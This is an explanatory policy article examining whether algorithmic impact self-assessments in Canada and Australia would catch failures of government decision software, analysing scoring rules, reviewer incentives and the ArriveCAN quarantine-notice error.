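# Would risk self-assessments have caught government algorithm failures?

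## What it means for a questionnaire to catch a failure

Governments use software called automated decision systems to make or support official decisions about people, such as who receives a benefit, who owes a debt and whose application deserves a second look. Some of these systems learn patterns from data. Others only apply rules that a programmer wrote, and they can do just as much damage.

Several governments now require agencies to complete a questionnaire before using such a system. Canada's federal departments complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), and agencies in New South Wales, Australia, complete the AI Assessment Framework (AIAF). Both are self-assessments, meaning that the organisation that builds or uses the system answers the questions. The answers determine a risk level, which sets the safeguards the agency must adopt. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's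 *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has four levels, from little or no impact to very high impact. The current form from Digital NSW, the state's digital agency, has three levels, low, medium and high.

Suppose a city pays a rent supplement to low-income tenants. Officers used to check each application by hand. Now a program looks up the applicant's income in the tax records and recommends that the officer approve or refuse the application. Before launch, the housing office fills in a form with questions about whether the program uses personal information, whether a wrong decision could cost someone money, and whether an applicant can appeal. The answers put the program at a fairly high risk level, so the office arranges an outside review and keeps an officer in charge of the final decision. Some months later, a tenants' group discovers that the program confuses people who share a name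 and a birth date, and that the city has been refusing tenants because of a stranger's salary.

Whether the form "caught" this depends on what one means by the word. On a demanding but fair reading, five conditions must all hold:

1. Scope: the rules oblige the agency to assess this system at all.
2. Level: the answers give the system a risk level high enough to bring serious safeguards.
3. Question: some question on the form points at the way the system actually goes wrong.
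4. Answer: the assessor answers that question correctly.
5. Consequence: the answer forces a change or a stop in time.

A questionnaire misses a failure if any one of the five conditions doesn't hold, so it can do fairly well on each condition and still miss most failures. If each condition held four times in five, independently of the others, all five would hold only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Real conditions are surely not independent, because an agency careless about one is probably careless about the rest, but the arithmetic gives a sense of how quickly the chance of catching a failure falls as conditions are added.

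### Where the chain can break

Whether an office has to complete the AIA depends on the scope of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive covers any technology that assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers, including systems built on fixed rules. But the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* excludes systems that only automate calculations or apply straightforward legal criteria, such as a minimum age of 18. It includes programs that recommend approving or denying benefits. The rent program could be described either way. An office that sees it as making a recommendation to an officer would fill in the form, but one that sees it as comparing income against a threshold may conclude that it doesn't have to, even though the faulty name-matching is the same in both cases.

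Applying the question condition requires distinguishing a failure mode from a harm. A failure mode is the specific way a system goes wrong. Here, the program attaches the wrong person's tax record. The harm is the result, which is that a tenant goes without the supplement and perhaps loses the flat. A form can cover harms thoroughly without covering the failure mode. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argue that AI policy in general does the same, with debates about whether systems are ethical that assume the systems work. They reviewed 283 failures reported from 2012 to 2021 and grouped the causes into tasks that no software could perform, engineering mistakes, breakdowns after launch, and false or inflated claims about what a product can do. In one of their examples, auditors of hiring software concentrate on whether protected groups pass at a sufficient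 rate and rarely mention checking that the software does its job. A housing office could likewise give excellent answers about appeals and privacy without anyone having to establish that the records belong to the right people.

Even if the form contains the right question, somebody has to know the answer and write it down. In Canada the responsible official is normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the program that will use the system, who has good reason to want it running. The answer can be wrong without anyone acting in bad faith. The supplier may say the matching works, the project team may repeat it, and the official may sign. When the official does not know the answer, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat instructs departments to choose the option with the lowest score, so on a question about risk, ignorance makes the system look less risky. *Bureaucratic Silences*,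 a study of Canada's public register of government AI, argues more generally that the effectiveness of impact assessments depends on institutional incentives and on how agencies carry them out.

A correct answer may also fail to prevent harm. After comparing assessments across fields such as privacy and the environment, Watkins, Moss and colleagues observe in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (2021) that an assessment mitigates nothing by itself; someone with the power to act has to use the information it supplies. Canadian departments complete the AIA at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production, which is early enough to stop a launch but may be too early to see the problem. The Treasury Board Secretariat warns that the risks are difficult to anticipate fully during development, and it requires later reviews for that reason. If the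 name-matching fault appears only with real applicants, a review six months after launch might find it, but whether that is "in time" depends on how many tenants the city has already refused.

### What a high rating tells you

The risk level alone is not enough to show that a form would have caught a failure, even if the form would have rated a notorious system "high risk".

The NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework* gives an example that shows why that inference fails. A public chatbot that helps people apply for government services is rated high risk because it could collect sensitive personal information and can influence the advice people receive, although nobody has found anything wrong with it. It would get the same rating whether its advice was perfect or terrible, provided it handled the same data for the same purpose. Digital NSW says the first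 part of the form measures intrinsic risk, which is the risk that comes with the kind of system it is, before anyone considers safeguards.

Watkins and colleagues worry more generally that the "impacts" on an assessment form, which stand in for harms and are chosen partly because an institution can record them, may not closely match what happens to people. A rating based on these impacts measures how much is at stake if the system fails, but gives little information about whether or how it will fail.

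Still, a high rating is useful because it prompts further review. For the chatbot, it triggers a privacy assessment, a cyber security and legal review, and a submission to the state's AI Review Committee. One of those reviewers might well ask the question that is missing from the form, but they might not. A privacy reviewer examining the rent program would want to know who can see the tax records and how long the city keeps them, and could approve both without asking whether the program picks the right record. So a high rating satisfies the level condition, but it doesn't show that the other four are met.

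### Filling in the form twice

The most direct test would be to track systems that agencies assessed before launch and see which ones later failed. Such cases are scarce, mostly because the assessment schemes are recent. Canada's directive took effect on 1 April 2019 and required compliance a year later, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021). New South Wales launched its AI Assurance Framework in March 2022 and gave it its current name in 2024, according to Digital NSW.

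Most of the well-known scandals are older than the risk self-assessments. The Dutch tax authority used its risk model for childcare benefits from 2013 to 2019, according to *AI Debris* (2026), a study of what failed AI systems leave behind. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that calculated welfare debts automatically, began in 2016, according to *Data Justice Stories* (2022), a collection of case studies. From 2016 to 2019, the New South Wales revenue office unlawfully used an automated system to recover unpaid debts. The ombudsman's findings on it came out only weeks before the state government's framework, according to iTnews' *NSW gov AI projects to face new risk regime*. ArriveCAN, the Canadian border app, is a rare example of a system that officials assessed before it failed.

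The older systems never faced the questionnaire, so one can only reconstruct an assessment by filling in the current form for them. Watkins and colleagues distinguish assessments before deployment, which try to predict what will happen, from assessments after deployment, which ask what would have happened had someone chosen differently. A reconstruction mixes the two awkwardly, because it applies a form designed for prediction to a system whose outcome is already known.

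Filling in the form twice makes this problem manageable. The first version uses the agency's own description of the system at the time, as found in project documents, public statements and evidence to parliament. The second uses what a later inquiry, court or auditor established. If the form for the rent program asked whether the agency had tested its data for accuracy, the housing office, trusting its supplier, would have said yes. The inquiry found that nobody had tested the matching, so the answer in the second version is no. The form asked the right question, but the wrong answer would have hidden the fault. If the form instead asked only whether the program uses personal information, the answer would be yes in both versions and the result would be the same, so the form would miss the fault even when answered accurately.

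A questionnaire might also flag a system as risky even when the agency describes it in flattering terms. The form can't do more than that, so the remaining question is whether anyone would have acted on the warning.

A weak form needs better questions, but when an agency gives wrong answers, someone outside it needs to check them. Adding more questions would probably just produce more wrong answers.

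It seems necessary to limit the second filling to facts that the agency knew or could have discovered when the form was due. An inquiry with subpoena powers and three years of complaints to read will find things that no official could have written down before launch. Counting those as wrong answers would be unfair to the officials and would make the form look more effective than it was.

### Hindsight and the choice of cases

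That restriction is hard to keep to because people who know how a story ended tend to judge the ending more likely than they would have beforehand, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In one experiment, *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants judging in hindsight gave the actual outcome an average probability of 61%, compared with 50% for judgments in foresight. Attempts to replicate the effect have not always succeeded. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a replication database, lists three attempts to repeat Baruch Fischhoff's original 1975 study, of which one succeeded and two failed. However, *Complexity in simulation-based education* calls the effect well supported, citing a literature of more than 800 articles. It also reports that safety experts see the bias in accident investigations, which is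 a concern here because inquiry reports supply the facts for the second filling.

The 61% experiment also suggests that people can set an outcome aside when told to, at least in a laboratory. When the researchers asked participants who had first judged in hindsight to judge as if in foresight, their estimates fell from 59% to 49%, about the same as the foresight judgments. The first filling requires much the same thing, with the advantage that the agency's own documents constrain the answers.

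The choice of cases is a harder problem to fix, because nobody reconstructs a system that worked. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes took the arguments of three admired studies in comparative politics that had selected their cases by outcome, and tested them on cases chosen without regard to outcome. The conclusions changed in all three. Medical researchers have measured a similar effect. According to *Diagnostic potential of extended inflammation parameters for sepsis identification*, evaluating a test on severely ill patients and healthy people typically inflates its sensitivity, the share of sick people it detects, by 15 to 30%. The paper therefore lowers its own figure of 88.5% to between 58% and 74% for ordinary emergency patients.

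Famous government failures are easier for a questionnaire to catch, as severe illness is easier for a medical test to detect. They affected many people, often poor ones, and involved money or family life, all of which raise a risk score. A questionnaire that flags them may still miss a small licensing system that wrongly refuses forty people a year. Its success rate on the scandals is therefore best read as an upper limit on its rate across all failures.

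### Hits and false alarms

A questionnaire that flags every system will catch every failure, so judging a questionnaire requires both its hit rate, which is the share of failing systems it flags, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound systems it flags. For example, a government might have 200 systems, 10 of which will fail badly.

| Form | Failing systems flagged (of 10) | Hit rate | Sound systems flagged (of 190) | False-alarm rate |
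|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 7 | 70% | 19 | 10% |
| Broad | 9 | 90% | 114 | 60% |
| Flags everything | 10 | 100% | 190 | 100% |

The broad form catches nine of the ten failures and the narrow form catches seven, but the broad form flags 123 of the 200 systems, while the narrow form flags 26. Picking 123 systems at random would catch about six failures, so the broad form catches about three more than chance. Picking 26 at random would catch one or two, so the narrow form catches five or six more than chance. False alarms also take up officials' time. Digital NSW puts the earlier version of its assessment at upwards of 40 hours. At that rate, the broad form's 114 needless assessments would take more than 4,500 hours.

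If an agency rates a benefits system high risk, adds safeguards, and nothing goes wrong, the rating may have been right and the safeguards may have prevented a failure, so it is hard to tell whether the rating was a false alarm. False alarms can be counted more reliably when the form identifies a particular fault and someone can check whether it was there.

Whether a written warning counts as catching a failure can depend entirely on how specific it has to be. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a different kind of warning from a questionnaire, the risk statements that companies file with the US securities regulator. It compared these statements with 1,901 incidents in which the companies' AI systems caused harm, and sorted the harms into 24 types. In half of the incidents, the company had disclosed the relevant type neither before the event nor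 in its next filing. For the same filings and incidents, the share missed fell to 42% when seven broad categories replaced the 24 types, and to 26% when a mention of any AI harm was enough.

The study also checked how much of the success was luck by shuffling the types of harm at random among each company's incidents within a year. Companies had disclosed the right type beforehand for 62% of system failures, such as errors and security holes, and the figure was still 54% after the shuffling. A company could therefore have achieved much of this success by listing common risks.

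A question on a government form like "Is the data accurate?" can also get too much credit, since almost any failure involves inaccurate data somewhere. For the rent program, the question deserves credit only if answering it honestly would have led someone to check how the program tells one tenant from another.

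## How the Canadian and Australian forms turn answers into a risk level

In Canada, the rent program's risk level would depend on its total points on the AIA, as a percentage of the maximum. Each answer carries a fixed number of points. In the prototype code that the Government of Canada released for the form, the points are part of each answer's label. In the worked example, a "yes" adds three points and a "no" adds none. Two officials who give the same answers therefore get the same level, but that level depends entirely on their answers and on the points that the form's designers assigned.

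### Where the points are

The current Canadian form has 65 questions about risk, which produce the raw impact score, and 41 about safeguards, which produce the mitigation score. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat publishes the maximum score for each area. The last column below is calculated from those maximums.

| Risk area | What the questions cover | Questions | Maximum points | Share of the total |
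|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, vulnerable clients, need for new legal authority | 10 | 22 | 13.0% |
| System | What the system can do, who built it, who answers for it | 9 | 17 | 10.1% |
| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs, whether it keeps learning | 9 | 15 | 8.9% |
| Decision | The kind of decision and the line of business | 1 | 8 | 4.7% |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health, income and the environment, and whether they can be reversed | 20 | 52 | 30.8% |
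| Data | Personal information, security classification, measures against bias and error | 16 | 55 | 32.5% |
| Total | | 65 | 169 | 100% |

The data questions carry slightly more points than the questions about what the system could do to people. That may be reasonable for a government that mostly worries about personal information, but it has some odd consequences for which combinations of answers reach which level.

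A score of 0–25% of the maximum is Level I, 26–50% is Level II, 51–75% is Level III and 76–100% is Level IV. Because the bands use whole percentages, a few scores fall between them, such as a raw score of 43, which is 25.4%. With ordinary rounding, Level II starts at 44 points, Level III at 86 and Level IV at 128.

The next table shows the highest level a system could reach if it scored the maximum in some areas and zero in the others. These levels are also calculated from the published maximums, before any credit for safeguards.

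| Full marks in | Points | Percentage | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 55 | 32.5% | II |
| Impact and decision only | 60 | 35.5% | II |
| Everything except impact and decision | 109 | 64.5% | III |
| Everything except data | 114 | 67.5% | III |
| Everything except impact | 117 | 69.2% | III |

The second row is the most troubling. Suppose a system could permanently do the worst harm the form describes to people's rights, health and income. If it scored nothing in the other areas, it would be at Level II, which the Secretariat defines as moderate impact. A system with no points for impact or for the type of decision could in principle reach Level III from points for its data, its algorithm and the circumstances of the project.

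No real system is at either extreme. Almost any benefits program uses personal information, so it gets some points for data even if no one thinks hard about its data. A system with the maximum score on impact and decision needs only 26 of the remaining 109 points to reach Level III, and most would probably get them. Level IV is much harder to reach because the same system would need 68 of the 109 points, including at least 14 for data.

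This happens because the scores are added, so a low score in one area offsets a high score in another. A system with a grave effect on people therefore gets a lower total if its data are simple. A designer could instead have let the worst answer set a minimum level. Simple data could then not pull a system with a severe impact below that minimum, but more systems would reach the higher levels, which would raise the false-alarm rate. Adding also has an advantage, because a system with a dozen middling problems gets a higher level than a system with one.

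A simple program can still score high without points from the algorithm questions. A fixed set of rules that scored nothing on those questions could still get up to 154 points, or 91%. If a form like this misses a rule-based system, the cause is more likely to be scope or a wrong answer than the points for technical sophistication.

*How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) describes repeated changes to the criteria, requirements and scoring since 2019, and reports that the team in charge regards the form as a work in progress. Version 0.10.0 of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* had around 80 questions, compared with 106 now. A Level II rating from a few years ago may reflect quite different answers from a Level II today, so the scores that departments have published may not be comparable across years.

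### What safeguards are worth

Safeguards count toward a mitigation score. If that score reaches 80% of its maximum, the form takes 15% off the raw impact score; otherwise it takes off nothing. The maximum is 77, and 80% of that is 61.6, so a department needs at least 62 points to get the reduction.

Suppose the rent program has a raw impact score of 95, which is 56.2% of the maximum and puts it at Level III. A mitigation score of 61 leaves it there, but a score of 62 triggers the 15% deduction, which lowers the impact score to 80.75, or 47.8%, and moves the program to Level II. That extra point determines whether an officer has to make the final decision on each tenant's application, as the requirements for each level show further down.

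The deduction lowers a system's level only if its raw score is not far above a boundary. With ordinary rounding, those scores are 44 to 50, 86 to 100 and 128 to 150. The deduction never lowers the level by more than one, and a raw score above 150 stays at Level IV whatever safeguards the department promises. This limits how much a department can gain from describing its safeguards optimistically, which seems wise because the department writes the description itself.

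The deduction may not reward the right safeguards. Consultation with clients, experts and other departments is worth at most 10 of the 77 points. The other 67 are for measures on data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. A department that earned all 67, or 87% of the maximum, would get the full deduction without consulting anyone.

A department can also leave out measures worth up to 15 points and still qualify for the deduction. In the rent program, the missing safeguard is a test of whether the software attaches the right person's tax record. If the housing office had good audit trails, a working appeals process and a completed privacy assessment, it could probably skip that test and still reach 62 points. Its level would then fall because of safeguards unrelated to the fault. The form adds the points for all safeguards together and applies the deduction to the whole raw score, whether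 or not those safeguards address the risks that produced it.

Safeguards that the department adopts later, because its level requires them, do not change the level unless the department completes a new AIA with updated information. This prevents a circle in which a high level triggers safeguards, the safeguards lower the level, and the lower level removes the duty to have them. The protection is only partial, because a department that fills in the form again can count its existing measures towards the 62 points.

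Departments can also try out different answers. The start page of version 0.10.0 showed the level and the scores, and said that officials could use the tool as often as they needed and that their answers stayed on their own computers. This is useful in a design aid, because a team that sees a high score can change the system before building it. But the team could instead change the wording of an answer, and the public would see a published form with a lower score in either case.

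### When the assessor doesn't know

The Secretariat tells departments to pick the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer. This makes a system look less risky on the risk questions, but it avoids overstating the system's safeguards, because a department that isn't sure whether it has an audit trail gets no points for one.

Not knowing a few answers can lower the raw risk score enough to change the level. The 16 data questions are worth 55 points, or about 3.4 each on average. If the housing office had a true raw score of 95 but didn't know the answers to four data questions of average value, and the true answer to each was the worst one, its score would drop to about 81, which is Level II. The full deduction for safeguards would lower the score by about the same amount.

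It also gives officials a poor incentive. Once a department has given an unknown risk the lowest score, investigating that risk can only raise the score or leave it unchanged, while investigating an unknown safeguard can only help. An official who wanted a low risk level would look into the safeguards and leave the risks unexamined. Most officials are surely not so calculating, but with a deadline approaching, they would probably postpone looking into the risks.

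The rule probably does the most harm when the team first completes the form, at the start of the design phase, when it knows least. The results guide which safeguards the team plans for. The team completes the form again shortly before launch, which is meant to confirm that the answers match the system as built. If the second form gives a higher risk level, the department has to add a peer review or redesign the decision process at a stage when delay costs the most.

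New South Wales gave the opposite instruction in the 2024 version of its framework, telling assessors who were unsure to assume that the risk was elevated. Learning more could then only lower the rating, so an agency that wanted a quick approval had a reason to check. This rule produces more false alarms, particularly from small agencies that buy software from a supplier and can't inspect how it works. It is still the better rule for catching failures, because an unknown risk at least reaches someone who might ask about it.

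The Canadian form has a partial remedy. The Secretariat tells departments to be ready to supply documents to support their answers, and recommends that people with expertise in the program, the data and the system fill in the form together. Both measures help with answers that somebody in the department could have found, but they don't change the score if nobody looks for those answers.

### What each Canadian level requires

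The risk level matters only because it determines which requirements apply. The table combines the peer review rules from the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* with the other main requirements from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 text of the directive.

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
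| Final decision | The system may decide alone | The system may decide alone | A human must decide | A human must decide |
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice, plus published documentation about the system | Notice, plus published documentation about the system |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

The deputy head is the most senior official in a department, and the Treasury Board is a committee of cabinet ministers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a work on the legal infrastructure for AI agents, likewise states that a human must make the final decision at the two highest levels.

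The largest step is from Level II to Level III. Up to Level II, software can refuse a benefit with no official involved, and nobody above the program's own management has to approve the launch. From Level III, a human has to make the decision and the deputy head has to approve the system. The rent program crossed this boundary with a single mitigation point. Requiring a human decision does little good if the officer has no way to see that the income on the screen belongs to a stranger, because the officer will then approve the same mistake.

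Peer review is the most important requirement for the answer condition. The reviewer's first task is to compare the department's answers with the available information and confirm the level. If discrepancies would require a new AIA, the reviewer should stop until the department has dealt with them. The final report has to state whether the department completed the form accurately. A reviewer who knows about record matching could well ask how the rent program distinguishes two tenants with the same name.

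Several features weaken this check. The department chooses the reviewer and may pay them, although it has to assess conflicts of interest and the guide recommends experts from outside the department. The reviewer examines the documentation "without necessarily replicating the outputs" and has access to the model only where possible. The guide suggests allowing one to three months. The department can decline a recommendation if it explains why. The assistant deputy minister in charge of the program, who is also responsible for the self-assessment, considers the report and the department's response before launch.

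The department must publish the review, or a plain-language summary, before the system goes into use. Publication arguably puts more pressure on officials than the reviewer's formal powers do, because an official who ignores a serious finding does so in public. The pressure is weaker when the department publishes only a summary, which it writes in consultation with the reviewer.

Peer review begins at Level II, so no reviewer has to look at a form that comes out at Level I. Wrong or missing answers can therefore place a system at Level I and exempt it from the review that could have caught them. One published AIA for a program that prioritises claims, completed on an older form, had a raw impact score of 30 and required no peer review or notice. Nothing suggests that its answers were wrong, but a form with badly wrong answers could show the same result.

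Some duties apply at every risk level, including the lowest. Departments must test and monitor outcomes, offer clients the available ways to challenge a decision, and consult their legal services unit before development or procurement begins. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests using the consultation to confirm, among other things, that the program has the legal authority to proceed with the automation and to collect the personal information it needs. Departments must consult the lawyers but don't need their approval, so officials can still launch a program over the lawyers' objections, though doing so carries some risk to their careers.

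### The current directive and its deadline for older systems

The Secretariat reviewed the directive for the fourth time in 2024 and 2025. The amended version gave departments until 24 June 2026 to bring systems developed or procured before 24 June 2025 into compliance, according to *SCITUS* (Etemad, 2026), a proposed compliance framework for Canadian organisations. The Button Newsletter's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector* gives the same dates. Amendments in April 2023 had also given existing systems a year to comply, but only for certain requirements, such as those on explanations, data governance and peer review.

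The deadline has passed, but the directive still doesn't cover every old system. It applies to systems that departments developed or procured after 1 April 2020. According to the Government of Canada's guide on scope, an older system has to comply only once a department significantly modifies it, for example by extending it to a new group of clients or upgrading its analytical functions. Routine maintenance, security patches and a move to cloud hosting don't count. A department that left a 2015 program alone would never have to fill in the form for it. Departments can also apply to a government-wide architecture board for an exception to particular requirements.

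The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) records the changes officials proposed during the fourth review. Several directly concern the ways a form can miss a failure.

The older text required departments to test data and models for unintended bias and other factors that might unfairly affect outcomes. The draft added accuracy to that list, although a separate clause already required accurate data. The distinction matters for the rent program, which could attach accurate tax records to the wrong people. Departments would catch that error by testing the program's results against cases with known answers, but not by testing the data alone.

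Another proposal would have departments record complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which officials overrode the system, and use these records to correct faults. This addresses faults that appear only with real applicants. In the rent program, the best available evidence would have been complaints from the first dozen tenants who said they had never earned the salary on their file. The older text required monitoring but did not explicitly require departments to collect complaints as part of it.

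The draft also proposed that peer reviewers examine the AIA, and it removed the option of publishing the system's specifications in an academic journal instead of commissioning a review. At the two lower levels, it would have required the assistant deputy minister's approval and a plain-language notice to clients. The 2023 text had required no approval at either level and no notice at Level I. Before launch, departments would have had to send the Secretariat a summary of how the system was fair, effective and transparent. The draft also dropped the section on the consequences of non-compliance, which had allowed any measure permitted by the Financial Administration Act. General rules on compliance presumably still apply, but the omission is odd in a draft that otherwise adds requirements.

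These proposals indicate what the officials thought was missing, but some may not have become binding. As the draft proposed, the current guidance asks reviewers to validate the AIA and requires departments to approve each update of the form. But legal consultation moved from subsection 6.3.10 in the draft to 6.3.12 in the current directive, so the final text evidently contains clauses that the draft did not.

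### New South Wales moves to an automatic rating

New South Wales first relied on the assessor's judgement and only later adopted something like the Canadian approach. Under its AI Assurance Framework of 2022, officials answered a long set of questions, considered what safeguards could do, and judged the residual risk, meaning the risk they believed would remain. A state committee could review the riskier projects, but it could only advise the agency, which made the decision.

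To judge residual risk, an assessor has to estimate how bad the danger is and how much the safeguards will reduce it. Both estimates are uncertain, and a team that believes in its project will tend to overestimate the reduction. The Canadian form caps the deduction for safeguards at 15%. A judgement of residual risk has no such cap, so an assessor could start with a grave danger, describe a human check and an appeals process, and end up with a low rating. For Robodebt or any similar scheme, much would depend on whether anyone tested the claim that the human check worked.

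The 2024 version listed six indicators of elevated risk, including the use of sensitive data and decisions with legal or similar consequences for people. Low scores elsewhere can offset a high score in a sum, but simple data would not cancel the indicator for legal consequences. This and the instruction to assume elevated risk when unsure made the 2024 version more cautious on paper than the AIA.

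The state has since redesigned the framework with Data61, the data science arm of Australia's national research agency. The NSW Government says the redesign replaces "lengthy, subjective self-assessments" with an approach that automatically identifies the right level of oversight. This cuts the time needed from days to less than 30 minutes. Low-risk systems pass through quickly, while higher-risk ones go to expert review, with extra safeguards such as bias testing and human-rights screening depending on the answers.

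This only partly removes the subjectivity. Two agencies with the same answers should now get the same rating, and an official can no longer enter the facts honestly and then lower the rating. But the agency still provides the answers, and a housing office that trusts its supplier will enter the same wrong answer. Canada's form has always computed the level automatically, and it still has the weaknesses described above, such as its treatment of unknown answers.

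The shorter time could help or hurt. A busy agency will actually complete a form that takes half an hour, and a high false-alarm rate would waste much less time. The 114 needless assessments in the earlier example would take 57 hours instead of more than 4,500, not counting the expert reviews that follow. But few officials will learn anything new about their system in half an hour. The old 40-hour version gave a team time to ask the supplier for test results, though teams may not have used it that way.

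So the redesigned framework relies more on what happens after the rating, such as the AI Review Committee's oversight of the public chatbot. Canada might not assess a similar chatbot, since the Government of Canada lists a chatbot that directs clients to government websites as outside the directive. A chatbot that also told people whether they were likely to qualify would be harder to classify. The Canadian rules depend first on whether the software contributes to an official decision about someone. In New South Wales, the chatbot did not have to contribute to such a decision to be rated high.

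### Western Australia and the Australian federal government

Western Australia's assessment form covers rule-based automation as well as AI. For systems like the rent program, this may matter more than any detail of the scoring, because owners who don't regard their program as AI won't fill in an AI-only form, however good its questions are. The wider scope also avoids Canada's awkward distinction between rules that replace someone's judgement and rules that merely apply the law, at least when owners are deciding whether to use the form. The later discussion of a study of 163 government systems considers how much difference a wider scope makes in practice.

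Australia's federal government has its own AI impact assessment tool, which relies on officials' judgment rather than a points score. An assessing officer completes the form and coordinates the process, and an approving officer signs off on the assessment, including its ratings of inherent risk (the risk before safeguards). The assessing officer can be a technical or risk specialist, or a policy or project officer from the business area that wants to use the system. Officers are supposed to seek comments from colleagues and relevant experts, and to record on the form whom they consulted.

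A second signature is a sensible addition, and naming the experts helps an auditor find out later who knew what. But both officers can work for the agency that wants the system, and the approving officer will often know only what the assessing officer has written about it. In the rent program, the approving officer might challenge a rating that looked too low for a decision about someone's housing, but to find the fault in the name-matching, they would have to doubt an answer that looked ordinary.

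## Two systems that were assessed before they failed: ArriveCAN and Amsterdam's welfare check

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Canada's ArriveCAN app collected health and travel information from people entering the country and worked out whether they had to quarantine. The Public Health Agency of Canada completed an AIA for part of the app in October 2021. Eight months later, a software update caused the app to order about 10,200 vaccinated travellers into quarantine. The officials' real answers to the AIA are on record, unlike in the older scandals.

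The Canada Border Services Agency built ArriveCAN for the Public Health Agency and launched it on 29 April 2020. Travellers made more than 29 million submissions before the health rules ended in October 2022, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Investigation into the contracting practices of the Canada Border Services Agency* (2026). The quarantine decision needed no machine learning. The app treated travellers as exempt from quarantine if, for example, their proof of vaccination was valid, they had a medical exemption, or they were children travelling with a vaccinated adult.

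### What the Public Health Agency assessed

The Open Government Portal lists the assessment, titled "ArriveCAN Proof of Vaccination Recognition", as released on 27 October 2021. The Government of Canada's description covers software that reads the text on a scanned vaccination certificate. It doesn't mention the rules for deciding who had to quarantine, or the messages the app sent to travellers after they entered the country.

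The agency reasoned that if ArriveCAN couldn't recognise a certificate, a border officer would inspect it by hand and decide what the traveller had to do. It therefore concluded that "the impact of the platform's outputs is both reversible and brief in duration". The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Erroneous quarantine notifications from ArriveCAN* (2023) quotes this passage and notes that it contributed to the assessment's result, Level II of four.

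The reasoning is sound for the failure the agency had in mind. When the app can't read a certificate, it sends the traveller to an officer, who can look at it and decide. But the example doesn't cover a case in which the app reaches a definite but wrong conclusion.

In Global News' *Experts warn ArriveCAN app could be violating constitutionally protected rights* (2022), Teresa Scassa, who holds a research chair in information law at the University of Ottawa, argued that two statements in the AIA couldn't both be true. One section says decisions "may be rendered without direct human involvement", while another says the app will only assist human decision-makers.

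The first statement is the directive's standard wording for what Levels I and II permit, and almost certainly not the agency's own description of the app. The form adds this wording to the results along with the other requirements for the level. The Government of Canada's Level I assessment of a program that prioritises claims has the same list of requirements, including an entry on human involvement. The first statement therefore covers what the agency was allowed to do, and only the second describes what it intended to do.

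That removes most of the contradiction, but Scassa still had a point. Level II allowed the agency to automate decisions that it had promised to leave to officers, and a reader of the published form couldn't tell whether the finished app would automate them. By July 2022 the app was sending people quarantine orders that no official had decided on.

### How the error got past the border officer

The border agency released version 3.0 of the app on 28 June 2022. The Privacy Commissioner's findings make it possible to follow the error from one system to the next:

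1. A traveller with an Apple device selects the people on the trip, saves the form and returns later to finish it.
2. The app fails to calculate whether the traveller is exempt from quarantine. The field for the answer, "quarantine_exempted", keeps its default value of "false".
3. At the border, an officer opens the submission in a separate program, the Contact Trace Desktop App. This program doesn't use or display the field. It makes its own assessment, which correctly shows that the traveller is vaccinated and exempt.
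4. The officer sees nothing to correct and lets the traveller in. Only a change made by the officer in the desktop program would have updated the field in ArriveCAN.
5. ArriveCAN still has the value "false", so it sends notifications and emails telling the traveller to quarantine and report symptoms, or risk a fine of up to $5,000.
6. The Public Health Agency receives the same wrong value. Its staff may then call travellers who haven't responded, believing that they are supposed to be in quarantine.

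The officer's check failed at step 4 because, to correct the app, the officer would have had to change something on a screen that already showed the right answer.

ArriveCAN had a coding error in how version 3.0 handled saved forms, and a design fault that made the quarantine order depend on the app's own field, whatever the officer had decided. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada wrote that an identifiable official should have to take some positive action before a system does anything adverse to a person, so that the software's suggestion never takes effect by default. With that design, the coding error would have left a wrong value in a database, but nobody would have received an order.

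### Why the tests and complaints didn't stop it sooner

The border agency had run more than 1,800 test cases on version 3.0 and more than 2,700 regression tests, which check that existing features still work after a change, but none detected the error. It later added 100 regression tests for the save feature, automated some of its testing and assigned more testers.

The agency argued that nobody can find every error before a release and that "reasonableness cannot be equated to perfection". The Commissioner agreed in general, but found that the agency hadn't shown that returning to a saved form on an Apple device was unusual or hard to foresee. That seems right, since people save a form to come back to it.

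The Commissioner also expected the agency to first identify the wrong outcomes that would hurt people most, then test for errors that could cause them. Ordering a vaccinated traveller to quarantine was an obvious example, and the agency already knew about the problem. Since at least 27 April 2022, its contact page had a form for people who were receiving quarantine notices even though they had qualified as fully vaccinated at the border.

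The agency also cited the emergency, saying that keeping up with government orders renewed every 30 or 60 days had forced it to compromise on its usual practices. The Commissioner was willing to allow for such compromises early in the pandemic, but not two years after the app's launch, particularly as the agency identified no urgent rule change to explain the error.

The Auditor General of Canada's *ArriveCAN* (2024) found that testing was poorly documented across the app's history. Of 25 major releases, 12 had no evidence of user testing, 10 had incomplete results and 3 had complete results. The audit cites version 3.0 as an example of what can go wrong when no one has made sure that testing is complete. The agency's figure of 4,500 test cases for that version is compatible with these findings, because the agency could have run many technical tests and still kept poor records of whether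 anyone tried the app as a traveller would.

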